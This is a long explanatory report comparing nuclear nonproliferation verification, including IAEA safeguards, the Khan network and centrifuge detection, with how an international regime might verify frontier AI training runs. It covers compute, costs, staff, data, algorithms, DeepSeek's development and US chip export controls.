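A state with an Additional Protocol must declare every building on a nuclear site, including those without nuclear material, which closes the gap that Iraq had used at Tuwaitha. It must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges and certain research. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. Elsewhere in the country they may take environmental samples and, if the results don't resolve a question, look around and measure radiation. If a state can't provide access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy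 the agency by other means, such as by offering access to a neighboring location. Governments had insisted on such limits to comply with their constitutions and protect their secrets. The same trade-off between transparency and security shaped other inspections.

If a state accepts the protocol, the agency can relax some routine inspections once it has concluded that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency first drew this conclusion in 1999.

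In about 2021, the IAEA counted 136 states with Additional Protocols in force, more than two-thirds of the states with safeguards agreements. Others have never accepted one, and Iran stopped implementing its own. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, allow inspection only of particular items. For these three states, the agency could therefore conclude only that those items had stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

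Even where the protocol applies, the agency searches for secret sites much less systematically than it counts declared material. At the end of 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of 132 states had undeclared material or activities. Baker examined four countries where the agency had investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, the inspectors had special powers from the Security Council. Baker found no case in which the agency's own procedures provided the first lead, though almost all his evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force.

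### Smaller plants and the Khan network

Iraq's industrial enrichment site was big enough to leave a trace, but a gas centrifuge plant can be too small to leave one. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, which partly separates the lighter uranium that a bomb or a reactor needs from the heavier kind. American officials foresaw the problem around 1960. A contractor reported to the Atomic Energy Commission that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small clandestine plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* (2012). The United States adopted a policy of denying the technology to other countries, and the National Security Archive describes Brazil as an early target.

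*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) uses the work of the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp to compare old enrichment plants with new ones. An older plant consumed nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Oak Ridge cost about $13.6 billion in 1996 dollars, though part of the gap reflects its size and wartime haste. The centrifuge plant's low power use also leaves much less for satellites to detect.

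Centrifuge technology spread partly through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch firm in the centrifuge industry in the 1970s and took designs back to Pakistan. His network of suppliers and middlemen later sold designs and parts abroad. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the technology's route from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya tried to buy an entire enrichment program. It gave up its weapons effort in December 2003, after Western governments had stopped a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way there.

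The network gave its customers the results of years of engineering by others, although parts and drawings did not give them the skill to run a plant. It also gave spies leads to follow. Baker lists informants and intercepted shipments among the ways governments monitor nuclear trade. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* recalls a 1991 Italian intelligence report that a university in Tehran had ordered a specialized magnet suited to centrifuges. Such an order can have an innocent purpose, but it helps investigators decide where to look. They may not have that kind of lead if a state makes its own parts.

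### Whether controls on supply still work

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the technical barrier to building centrifuges ended in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge has changed little since the 1960s, while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now build the machine without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, he counted 14 countries that had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. According to MIT News, he also found that existing policies would not have prevented the past cases he examined.

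Kemp adds that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect. If states can build one at home and hide it, institutions that restrict technology will not be enough. He wants governments to concentrate on addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as the threats they face.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit a robust system of controls for this. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that even a civilian nuclear industry seldom leads to a bomb. It also points out that several countries now developing nuclear power, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are in unstable regions and may have reasons to want a bomb.

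The small number of nuclear powers is consistent with Kemp's argument that if many states could enrich uranium and did not make weapons, they probably had reasons other than inability. But those reasons may include inspections, since a government that expects discovery also expects sanctions or an attack. Building a centrifuge is also only one step. A state must then run thousands of hours of enrichment without accidents and do the weapon engineering that took earlier programs years. Iraq and Libya both relied on foreign help with centrifuges, so export controls could at least delay them and expose a purchase. Kemp's evidence is strongest against the belief that such controls can keep a capable and patient state from succeeding. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a response to Kemp's article, Jenkins writes that the choice between restricting supply and reducing demand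 has divided American specialists since 1945, and doubts that one article will settle it.

Centrifuges make safeguards harder at declared plants too, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculate that a state could produce 17 significant quantities a month by converting one-eighth of a large commercial plant. With monthly inspections, the warning might come after the state had enough material for several weapons. The agency has added unannounced visits to enrichment plants, and some critics want it to shorten its detection goals.

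Allison and Herzog expect AI to make secret nuclear programs harder to detect, since it could replace some of the expertise these programs now need. They model a race between technologies that help states build weapons and technologies that help others detect that work. In their simulations, AI speeds up the weapons technologies along a smooth curve while detection improves in steps, and uncertainty about what states are hiding grows. This result depends on the growth rates they assume, so it is only a warning about what could happen.

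### Baker's comparison of three systems

Baker examined how well verification had worked across nuclear arms control, comparing nonproliferation treaties with the limits Washington and Moscow placed on their own arsenals and with the bans on nuclear tests.

| Agreements | How parties verify them | How the system grew | Known record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the spread of weapons | Material accounts, inspections, seals, cameras and intelligence tips | First inspection in 1962, comprehensive agreements from 1972, Additional Protocol in 1997 | No significant diversion from declared sites; early agreements missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria |
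| US-Soviet and US-Russian limits | Satellites, exchanges of data and inspections at declared bases | Satellites alone in 1972, inspections from 1987, extended to long-range missiles in 1991 | One allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with inspections |
| Test bans | Instruments that detect sound waves, tremors and airborne particles | National sensors from 1963; about 300 international sensors, under construction for more than two decades after 1996 | No clear violation; the network detected all six North Korean tests |

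Every strong system in the table replaced a weaker one, and the full development took decades, partly for political reasons. Early in the agency's history, governments would have regarded an unannounced inspection as a violation of sovereignty. They accepted more access after years of experience with limited inspections and, in the case of the Additional Protocol, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear program showed how dangerous the gap in inspections was. Reforms that the agency could adopt under existing authority arrived much sooner than those that each state had to ratify.

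According to Baker, the strongest system in each group has had no known major failure, but few states have tested these systems. He knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapon while an Additional Protocol was in force. Inspectors found traces of undeclared activity there but could not establish the details. Successful cheating might also remain secret. Baker thinks much of it would eventually become public, because a state has to let its enemies know about a weapon to deter them, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did.

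Detecting a violation did not always lead to a remedy. The first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but the diplomacy that followed did not stop it from getting the bomb. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned, then left the treaty when the dispute continued.

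Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, draws a cautiously hopeful lesson for AI. If a treaty covered only very large training runs, inspectors could count specialized chips much as they count nuclear material, and he estimates that inspections would cost roughly no more than states already accept. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Such a treaty would first require a way to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, and a modest inspection system that governments could expand when they had the will.

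He also identifies places where the comparison fails. Centrifuges that produce weapon-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, and he knows of nothing similar that would reveal a secret AI facility. Nuclear inspectors have never had to determine from source code or a trained model whether a treaty was violated, so nuclear history offers no method for doing it.

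## A frontier AI training run in 2026

Baker's idea of counting chips like nuclear material depends on how many chips a very large training run needs. The largest run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and hardware, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. That is about 25 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 needed two years earlier.

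Later models may have used more compute, but their developers seldom publish enough to tell. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with other models to estimate its training compute at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and marks the figure "speculative". The numbers for Grok 4 are also uncertain, because they come largely from xAI's often vague public statements.

### Chips and electricity

Analysts measure the combined computing power of different AI chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. xAI trained it at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites, Colossus 1 had grown to about 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025. If every chip had worked on the model, the run would have lasted about 51 days.

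The electricity follows from the hours. An H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 to cover the other computer equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then takes three-quarters of the result because the average draw during training is below the peak:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kWh

About 31 average wind turbines produce that much electricity in a year. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, it cost between $25 million and $62 million.

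Data centers have since grown far beyond what Grok 4 needed. For late 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 is second at 946, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. These figures count only power the sites can already draw. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so if the whole site could work on one model, it would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

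Developers can also get more computation from the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a long run ties up chips while hardware and methods improve, so developers may soon have to rely on adding chips alone.

Only a few companies can supply those chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Google designs its own with help from Broadcom. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced designs with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts between one and three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group,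 whose member governments coordinate nuclear export controls. A state that wants to build its own chips therefore has a harder task than one that wants to build centrifuges.

AI chips are not rare, even though few companies supply them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and Epoch AI says global spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. At the end of 2025, those four companies and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Most AI computing probably serves purposes other than frontier models, so an inspector who counted every chip would mostly be counting chips in ordinary commercial use. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, has few civilian uses.

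### What a run costs

There are two ways to state the price of the hardware, and they differ by a factor of about twenty. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge a training run only for the value that the chips lose while the run lasts, since the owner can use them again:

cost ≈ V × (h ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the server and network; h is the total number of chip-hours; 8,760 is the number of hours in a year; and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value as better ones appear. With electricity added, the cost of training GPT-4 comes to $40 million, but buying the hardware cost about $800 million.

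Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, whether the calculation uses rental prices or depreciation. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion to build, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a site with 200,000 H100-equivalents would cost $10 billion. A newcomer has to raise a sum of that size or rent from a company that already has. Many smaller developers rent, including the Chinese company MiniMax, which does all its research on rented chips.

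Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time and found that the cost of a final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate the most expensive run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. The trend would have put a run in mid-2025 at about $310 million, and Grok 4 cost more than that. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put current frontier runs at about $500 million in computing alone and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. An increase of two to twenty times is too wide a range to confirm or refute the earlier trend. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put cost growth at two to three and a half times a year and conclude that only a handful of states will be able to train models at the leaders' pace.

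Keeping up with the leaders is therefore getting harder, although a training run of any given size is getting easier. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A treaty with a fixed compute threshold would have to cover more developers every year.

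### Costs outside the final run

These figures leave out most of the computing used to develop a model. Before a final run, a developer's researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies, two of which had published their accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong.

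| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run from its likely size, the rental price of chips and how efficiently the company used them. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a higher share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

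A small final run can also hide a larger research effort. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less computing for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but more for developing the model as a whole. The company's research computing was on course to cost about $9 billion in 2025. If an agreement limited only final runs, inspectors would monitor the activity that matters most for the finished model but makes up perhaps a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing.

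Denain and Wu argue that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a newcomer that learns the answer from someone else can skip much of the expense. It should therefore spend a larger share of its money on its final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

### People and their know-how

Cottier and colleagues examined the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. They assumed that all the computing for a model came to between 1.2 and 4 times the final training run. Denain and Wu's later figure for OpenAI is about ten times the final run, though it covers everything the company's researchers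 did in a year. If experiments cost more than Cottier and colleagues assumed, staff made up a smaller percentage of the total.

The teams that build frontier models have grown quickly. OpenAI credited 25 people on GPT-3 in 2020 and 284 on GPT-4 three years later, and Google credited 941 on Gemini Ultra. Many of them worked on the model only part-time. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the median GPT-4 contributor spent 20 percent of their time on it, which makes the 284 equivalent to about 57 full-time staff. Even Gemini Ultra's 941 contributors are far fewer than the 3,000 technical staff at wartime Los Alamos.

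Pay is high because few people have done this work. Using pay data from Google and a survey of AI jobs, Cottier and colleagues estimated that one employee costs between $210,000 and $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000. Most of the uncertainty came from company shares, which might be worth $35,000 or $490,000 a year. These figures cover researchers, engineers and managers together, so they are a poor guide to pay for the few people rival companies compete for hardest.

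Some of the skill lies in keeping a large cluster busy. In a run with tens of thousands of chips, some will fail every day. Engineers have to notice the fault, replace the part and restart from a saved copy before much computing time is lost. Denain and Wu assumed that, during the main part of training, the Chinese developers' chips did between 15 and 35 percent of the arithmetic they theoretically could. A team at the top of that range gets more than twice as much computation from the same hardware as a team at the bottom. Engineers learn much of this skill on the job, as weapons designers did, and only a few companies own clusters large enough to learn on.

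AI systems may take over part of this work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, had recently been doubling about every month. Epoch AI measured this use in dollars, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which does not show how much human work the agents replaced. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents beat people at two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. That comparison predates the agents OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

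Better agents would let a newcomer manage with fewer specialists, but it is less certain that they would help it catch up, because the leading developers get the best agents first and have more chips to run the experiments the agents propose. The newcomer's access to agents may also depend on a foreign government. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A government cannot cut off access to an already released open-weight model in this way.

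If agents replace researchers, money will move from salaries to chips. AI development would then look more like the Manhattan Project, where nearly all the spending went to things an inspector could have counted.

### Data

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns from material mostly from the internet. Bengio and colleagues write that training sets have grown about two and a half times a year, from billions to trillions of data points. A newcomer can also collect public web pages, but raw pages make poor training data. Developers remove duplicates and harmful material and balance the subjects, and they often keep their methods secret.

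Other data is harder to get. Publishers and archives sell licenses, which favors wealthy buyers. Companies with popular products have records of what people ask and where the model fails, which a newcomer cannot collect until it has its own users. The owner can sell the same archive to any number of buyers, so neither kind is scarce in the way fissile material is.

The later stages of training need specially made material. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers and penalize it for bad ones. Software can grade answers in mathematics and programming, which lets the model practice on a huge scale. But people must first write problems that are hard enough to be useful, build the simulated workplace where the model will attempt them, and design a test that it can't pass by cheating. Once the model reliably solves a set of problems, developers need harder ones. Bengio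 and colleagues call this stage highly labor-intensive, although developers increasingly use other models to generate part of the material.

Companies keep most of their spending on training data secret. Cottier and colleagues left data purchases out of their estimates, so a frontier model costs more than they estimated, by an unknown amount. Experts disagree about whether a shortage of high-quality data will slow the growth of training runs. A verifier would find little to count, since a training set fits on ordinary storage.

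### Published and secret algorithms

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Textbooks, papers and free software explain how to train one. A competent group with enough chips could build a model from this material, as the Livermore physicists designed a bomb from published sources, but the model would probably lag behind the leading ones.

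The leading companies keep the details of their best methods secret, including the mixture of data, the settings that keep a very large run stable and the order of the later training stages. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, cites Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who considers small experiments essential before a long and costly run. A developer that chooses the wrong method may not find out until it has spent the money.

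Grok 4 suggests that these methods matter. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any previous model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors such as GPT-5. Transformer reports that some observers suspect xAI lacked improvements that other laboratories had made. If they are right, half a billion dollars of computing did not make up for the missing improvements. One model is weak evidence, however, and xAI may have made other mistakes.

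Secrets also leak. Denain and Wu mention leaks through publications, rumors, training on a rival's outputs, and working backwards from a model's behavior. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough, and this knowledge also helped every nuclear program after the first.

In 2023 a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection against competitors. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, disagreed about the most capable models, because training them costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and talent, data and computing power are limited. They expected intense competition among models just behind the frontier. The rising cost of the largest training runs supports their view of the frontier, and the number of developers that have followed supports the expectation, shared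 by the memo and the paper, of competition behind it.

### Comparison with nuclear weapons

| AI input | A frontier model | Nearest nuclear equivalent | What an outsider can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4; $35 billion for the largest data center | Fissile material: 84% of Manhattan Project spending at the two main production sites; perhaps $20 million for a small centrifuge plant in 2014 | Chips and power at known sites; uranium and plutonium at declared plants |
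| Expertise | 284 credited contributors for GPT-4, 941 for Gemini Ultra; 29–49% of development cost for four models | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos; over 1,000 people on weapons work in Britain | Very little in either case |
| Data | Trillions of data points, plus specially made training tasks; price mostly secret | Measurements from experiments and weapon tests | Large nuclear tests, but not training data |
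| Algorithms | Basic design public, best methods secret | Basic bomb design: three person-years from open sources | Nothing in either case |

In today's dollars, the whole Manhattan Project cost somewhat more than New Carlisle. The comparison favors a newcomer to AI, because a data center, unlike a bomb factory, earns money from customers. The shares of spending aren't fully comparable either. The 84 percent includes the wages of everyone who worked at Oak Ridge and Hanford, while Cottier and colleagues counted only research staff, not the people who run the data center. Even so, research talent seems to take up a much larger share of the budget in AI, where it is as hard to observe as it was at Los Alamos.

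*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that AI resembles nuclear weapons only in its physical inputs. Advanced chips are the counterpart of enriched uranium, and few actors have enough of them. But a nuclear power plant can run without any process that yields bomb material, whereas the same AI system can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Moving reactors or centrifuges across a border attracts attention, while a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. Companies also lead AI development, having built 51 notable models in 2023 compared with two built by governments. Klyman and Piliero therefore favor putting most of the effort into rules of behavior, like those in the 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet warships approach one another.

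*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, considers the same chips but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Belfield thinks nuclear institutions are a good model for governing frontier training because it requires scarce, expensive hardware. He proposes an international agency that would set safety standards for the largest runs, check that companies follow them and share the benefits with poorer countries. It would begin by reviewing published documents and monitoring remotely, and later send auditors into data centers. The IAEA also started small, with guidelines for research reactors and small power reactors. States that refused the new agency's standards could not import advanced chips.

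Belfield answers three objections. Some critics point out that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons by 1957 but do not agree about AI. He expects tests of new models to supply the missing evidence, though a laboratory test may persuade fewer governments than Hiroshima did. Other critics say that AI is intangible software. He accepts this of the finished model but not of the training. Others consider the IAEA a failure. He replies that most assessments are more favorable, and the agency's record at declared sites supports him, though Iraq showed that success at those sites gave little assurance about hidden ones.

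Klyman and Piliero's figure of 51 models is weak evidence because it includes many that were nowhere near the frontier. Belfield counts five to ten companies that matter, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Private ownership is not in itself an obstacle to verification, since IAEA inspectors visit commercial plants. Klyman and Piliero are right that AI has no line between peaceful and military work, but the line in nuclear work is less sharp than they suggest, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

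Klyman and Piliero's strongest point is that Belfield's agency would have little control over models that anyone can download. When they wrote, many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download, and users could cheaply remove the safety measures. They concede that governments can use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models. So the dispute is mostly about how valuable it is to control a capability for the year or two before it spreads. That delay is valuable if the newest models are the dangerous ones and defenders can use the time, but much less so if an older model is dangerous enough.

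Belfield's case also depends on assumptions about future training runs. He expects a run in 2030 to use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times as many as Grok 4, with tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. He accepts that the case for his institutions becomes much weaker if larger runs stop bringing worthwhile gains, if better algorithms do the same work with far fewer chips, or if developers learn to spread one run over many small sites. Growth on the scale he expects would also create a problem for inspectors, because a run could finish between inspections. The IAEA usually waits at least a month between inspections, and New Carlisle could already, in principle, repeat the Grok 4 run in half that time.

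## DeepSeek, a new entrant under chip export controls

Belfield's proposed agency would deny advanced chips to states that refused its standards. The United States has tried to deny them to China since October 2022, though for military rather than safety reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known test of this policy, because it released models close to the best American ones while the export controls were in force.

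### From a hedge fund to V4 Pro

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for the fund before the US government stopped their sale to China. He set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. It therefore began with a large cluster, engineers who knew how to run one, and trading profits to pay for research.

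DeepSeek released its language model V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek 2026). R1 is a reasoning model built on V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both are open-weight. In DeepSeek's own tests, published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 made the company famous and alarmed investors, who had assumed that such models required far more money.

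DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026 and made V4 Pro generally available on 13 August. By then it had strong Chinese rivals, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. It had also raised about $7.4 billion in June, its first outside money, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). That sum was more than a thousand times the training cost it had become famous for.

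### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It counted the chip-hours for three stages: pre-training, extra training on long texts, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason. It then multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 chip-hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

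On 2,048 chips, this comes to about 57 days. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To do that much arithmetic in the stated time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its theoretical speed at ordinary precision, which is normal for a well-run cluster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general cost model to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. So the claim doesn't require a secret breakthrough or a larger hidden cluster. But both checks rely on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of training data, which nobody outside the company can confirm.

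The calculation is sound, but it covers very little of what DeepSeek spent. The company itself excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. Other costs are missing too:

- At the New Carlisle price of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, a data center for 2,048 such chips would cost about $100 million.
- Salaries and the collection of data cost extra.
- V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, which DeepSeek had to train separately.

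If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the research computing for V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them slower versions made for China. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. If the chip estimate is right, V3's final run used about one in 25 of these chips.

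R1 cost even less. CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026), a Russian news report, gives DeepSeek's figure of $294,000, which covers turning an existing model into a reasoning model but excludes the cost of V3.

### Methods that saved compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better even though it took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, about eleven times as many as V3, and used better chips. DeepSeek achieved most of this saving by combining several methods.

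V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, most of them divided among many small networks called experts. A router selects eight experts for each token, and the rest are not used. The model can therefore store a great deal while using only about one-eighteenth of its weights on any one token.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But small errors accumulate when a chip adds up thousands of products. In one test on the H800, the error reached nearly 2 percent, so the engineers moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, 8-bit training then came within 0.25 percent of the usual method, measured by how well the models predicted text.

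The H800 made communication between chips the harder problem. Nvidia had slowed the links between these chips to satisfy the first American export controls, and a mixture-of-experts model constantly sends data across them. Without changes, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and wrote a schedule that let chips exchange data for one batch while computing another.

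*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, on a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as the previous model and a tenth of the memory to store the text it has already processed. Training was less smooth than for V3, with sudden jumps in error. The engineers published two remedies, although they admit that they don't fully understand why these work. At a secretive company, such knowledge would have stayed with the staff, as it did at Los Alamos, but any competitor can read about both remedies.

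### Staff and data

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution at Stanford traced the careers of about 200 people named on DeepSeek's papers in 2025. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Successful nuclear programs had usually sent their first scientists abroad, which left evidence for outsiders to find. DeepSeek left little such evidence. Restrictions on student visas would have had a limited effect on this team.

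DeepSeek more than doubled its training data, from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 to 33 trillion for V4 Pro. The data consists of web pages, mathematics, code and long documents, with more scientific papers in V4. DeepSeek filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk, because models can deteriorate when they train on too much machine-made text. These changes to the data leave nothing that an outsider could count.

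### The evidence for distillation

American officials and companies say that DeepSeek also took a shortcut through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is ordinary, and DeepSeek openly uses it with its own models. The dispute is about whether DeepSeek distilled American models, whose owners forbid it.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek's upcoming model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official offered no evidence, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and attributed more than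 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic sells a competing product and favors export controls, and outsiders cannot examine its logs.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added them on purpose. This is plausible, since such pages are common online, but DeepSeek was also conceding that V3 learned something from its rivals.

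Even if Anthropic's count is right, 150,000 exchanges are a negligible part of V4's 33 trillion training tokens, so they cannot explain its general knowledge. They might explain some of its skill at particular tasks, since DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to teach much smaller models to reason. The best-documented distillation in V4 used DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then merged their skills into one model. This method compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to every possible next token, and customers of closed American models normally cannot see those models' full probabilities. The public evidence suggests that American models may have saved DeepSeek some work in the later stages of training, but does not show that DeepSeek depended on them.

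### Four years of chip rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls, which it says are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. Each revision closed a gap in the previous rule.

| Date | Measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stops sales of the fastest chips, judged by speed and by links to other chips | Nvidia designs the H800 with slower links |
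| October 2023 | Judges chips by computing power for their size; extends licensing to some 40 countries | H800 sales to China end; Chinese companies rent chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricts the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chip-making equipment | Chinese chips remain scarce |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which limits how much computing power most countries can import | BIS announces in May that it will not enforce the rule |
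| December 2025 | Allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies | Shipments still stalled in February 2026 |
| November 2026 | Requires licenses for chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Operators have 90 days to apply |

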